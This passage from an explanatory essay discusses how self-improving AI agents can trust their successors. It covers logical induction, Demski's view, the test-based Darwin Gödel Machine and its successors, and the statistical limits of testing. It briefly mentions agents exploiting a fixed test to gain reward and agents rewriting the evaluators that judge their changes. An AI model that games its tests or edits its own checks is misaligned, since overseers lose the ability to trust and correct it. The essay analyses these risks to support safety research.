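The case φ = ⊥ shows how much weaker the theorem is than the schema for PA, which then becomes Con(PA). The theorem implies only that a logical inductor expects, with an error that vanishes in the long run, not to believe ⊥ on the specified day. This claim is about a finite calculation, like the goals with a deadline in earlier sections, so Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent the inductor from believing it.

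For an agent that wants to rely on its later beliefs, this is an improvement. The later self runs the same algorithm, has thought for longer, and has not been weakened to make it trustworthy. But the theorem doesn't bound the current error. Garrabrant and colleagues list slow convergence and inefficient use of computing resources among the drawbacks of their construction. They also note that a logical inductor does not make decisions. The parent in the earlier sections had to judge what a successor, possibly of a different design, would do, and a theorem about the later beliefs of the same algorithm covers only part of that.

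Rogers also objected that logical induction assumes a fixed interpretation of its sentences. The commenter replied that the algorithm isn't given the intended interpretation, and that its probabilities reflect uncertainty about which model of PA is the right one. The commenter suggested that people may be in the same position, since it isn't clear that we can pick out the ordinary numbers exactly.

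### Why Demski lost interest in the Löbian approach

Abram Demski, who made Troll Bridge well known, has continued to work on how an agent can trust its successors, but says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that the probabilistic solutions look much less suspicious than those for proof-based agents. He also thinks that maximising expected value better describes what agents do.

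Demski's other reason is that the proof-based agent has to prove each individual action safe. He would rather have the agent's designers prove safety properties of the system as a whole. They would show that these properties carry over from one version to the next under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, then check what happens when the assumptions fail slightly.

He still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation, but he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma there. That fits the earlier results, since the lemma holds for notions of belief weaker than proof.

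Someone asked Demski whether a system could avoid the problem by keeping its learning algorithm fixed and letting only what it learns become more powerful. Demski doubted this would work. If we don't understand the algorithm, we can't rule out that it produces agents inside itself with their own views about self-improvement. We also can't rely on what the algorithm would eventually converge to, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

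### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system (DGM) that drops this requirement and tests its rewrites instead. DGM consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round, it picks parent agents from an archive, has each one modify its own code, tests the resulting agents, and adds those that still work to the archive. Keeping more than just the best agent so far lets later rounds build on versions that did not look promising at first.

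Agents can change their tools and the way they work, but *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the underlying language models stay frozen. The procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents is also fixed.

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), DGM, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model, raised its score from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Two later systems reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a small set of problems from the same family, but they used other language models, so these scores don't show how much the methods improved.

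Most of the successors change how the search works or how much of the system it can alter:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do, because a good score today doesn't always lead to good successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice one can only estimate it.
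- *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the mechanism that proposes improvements editable too. In DGM that mechanism is hand-written for coding tasks.
- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents handled the same task, in order to work out which inherited traits helped.
- *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also evolves the evaluators. It argues that a fixed test can become too easy, can have biased judges, and can reward agents for exploiting the test.

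None of these systems runs into the Löbian obstacle, because no agent in them has to vouch for its successor. In DGM, a fixed outer procedure runs the tests and decides which agents to keep. The people who chose the benchmark and wrote that procedure supply the trust that the parent agent could not. The more of the procedure the agents can rewrite, the more important it is to justify changes to the part that judges changes. The Red Queen system accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator, so it also keeps something fixed.

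Testing is a good way to show that a program solves particular problems. It doesn't require assuming that a theory is sound, and it works for programs too complicated for anyone to prove much about. It also catches mistakes in the description of the world, such as Rogers's missing rule about castling. A proof from the wrong axioms would contain the same mistakes.

Testing is much worse at establishing that something never happens. If a new version passes 300 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, provided that the tests resemble its later use. A 1% risk is too high if it recurs with every self-modification, which was Yudkowsky's original argument for proofs. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million, testing alone would require about three million tests without a failure for every modification. A successor might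 also face situations that the tests didn't cover. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes this point about DGM and similar systems, whose benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety or improvement outside the tested tasks.

Choosing among many versions weakens the evidence further. Suppose 100 versions are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. On a test of 60 problems, the best of them will typically score around 66% by luck, and a system that keeps the top scorer will record an improvement that isn't real. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that keep changing which versions they could become, and finds that a better score on held-out data is not enough unless the range of reachable versions stays limited relative to the amount of data. So one has to know something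 about the whole range of possible successors before testing any of them, and the tests don't supply that knowledge.
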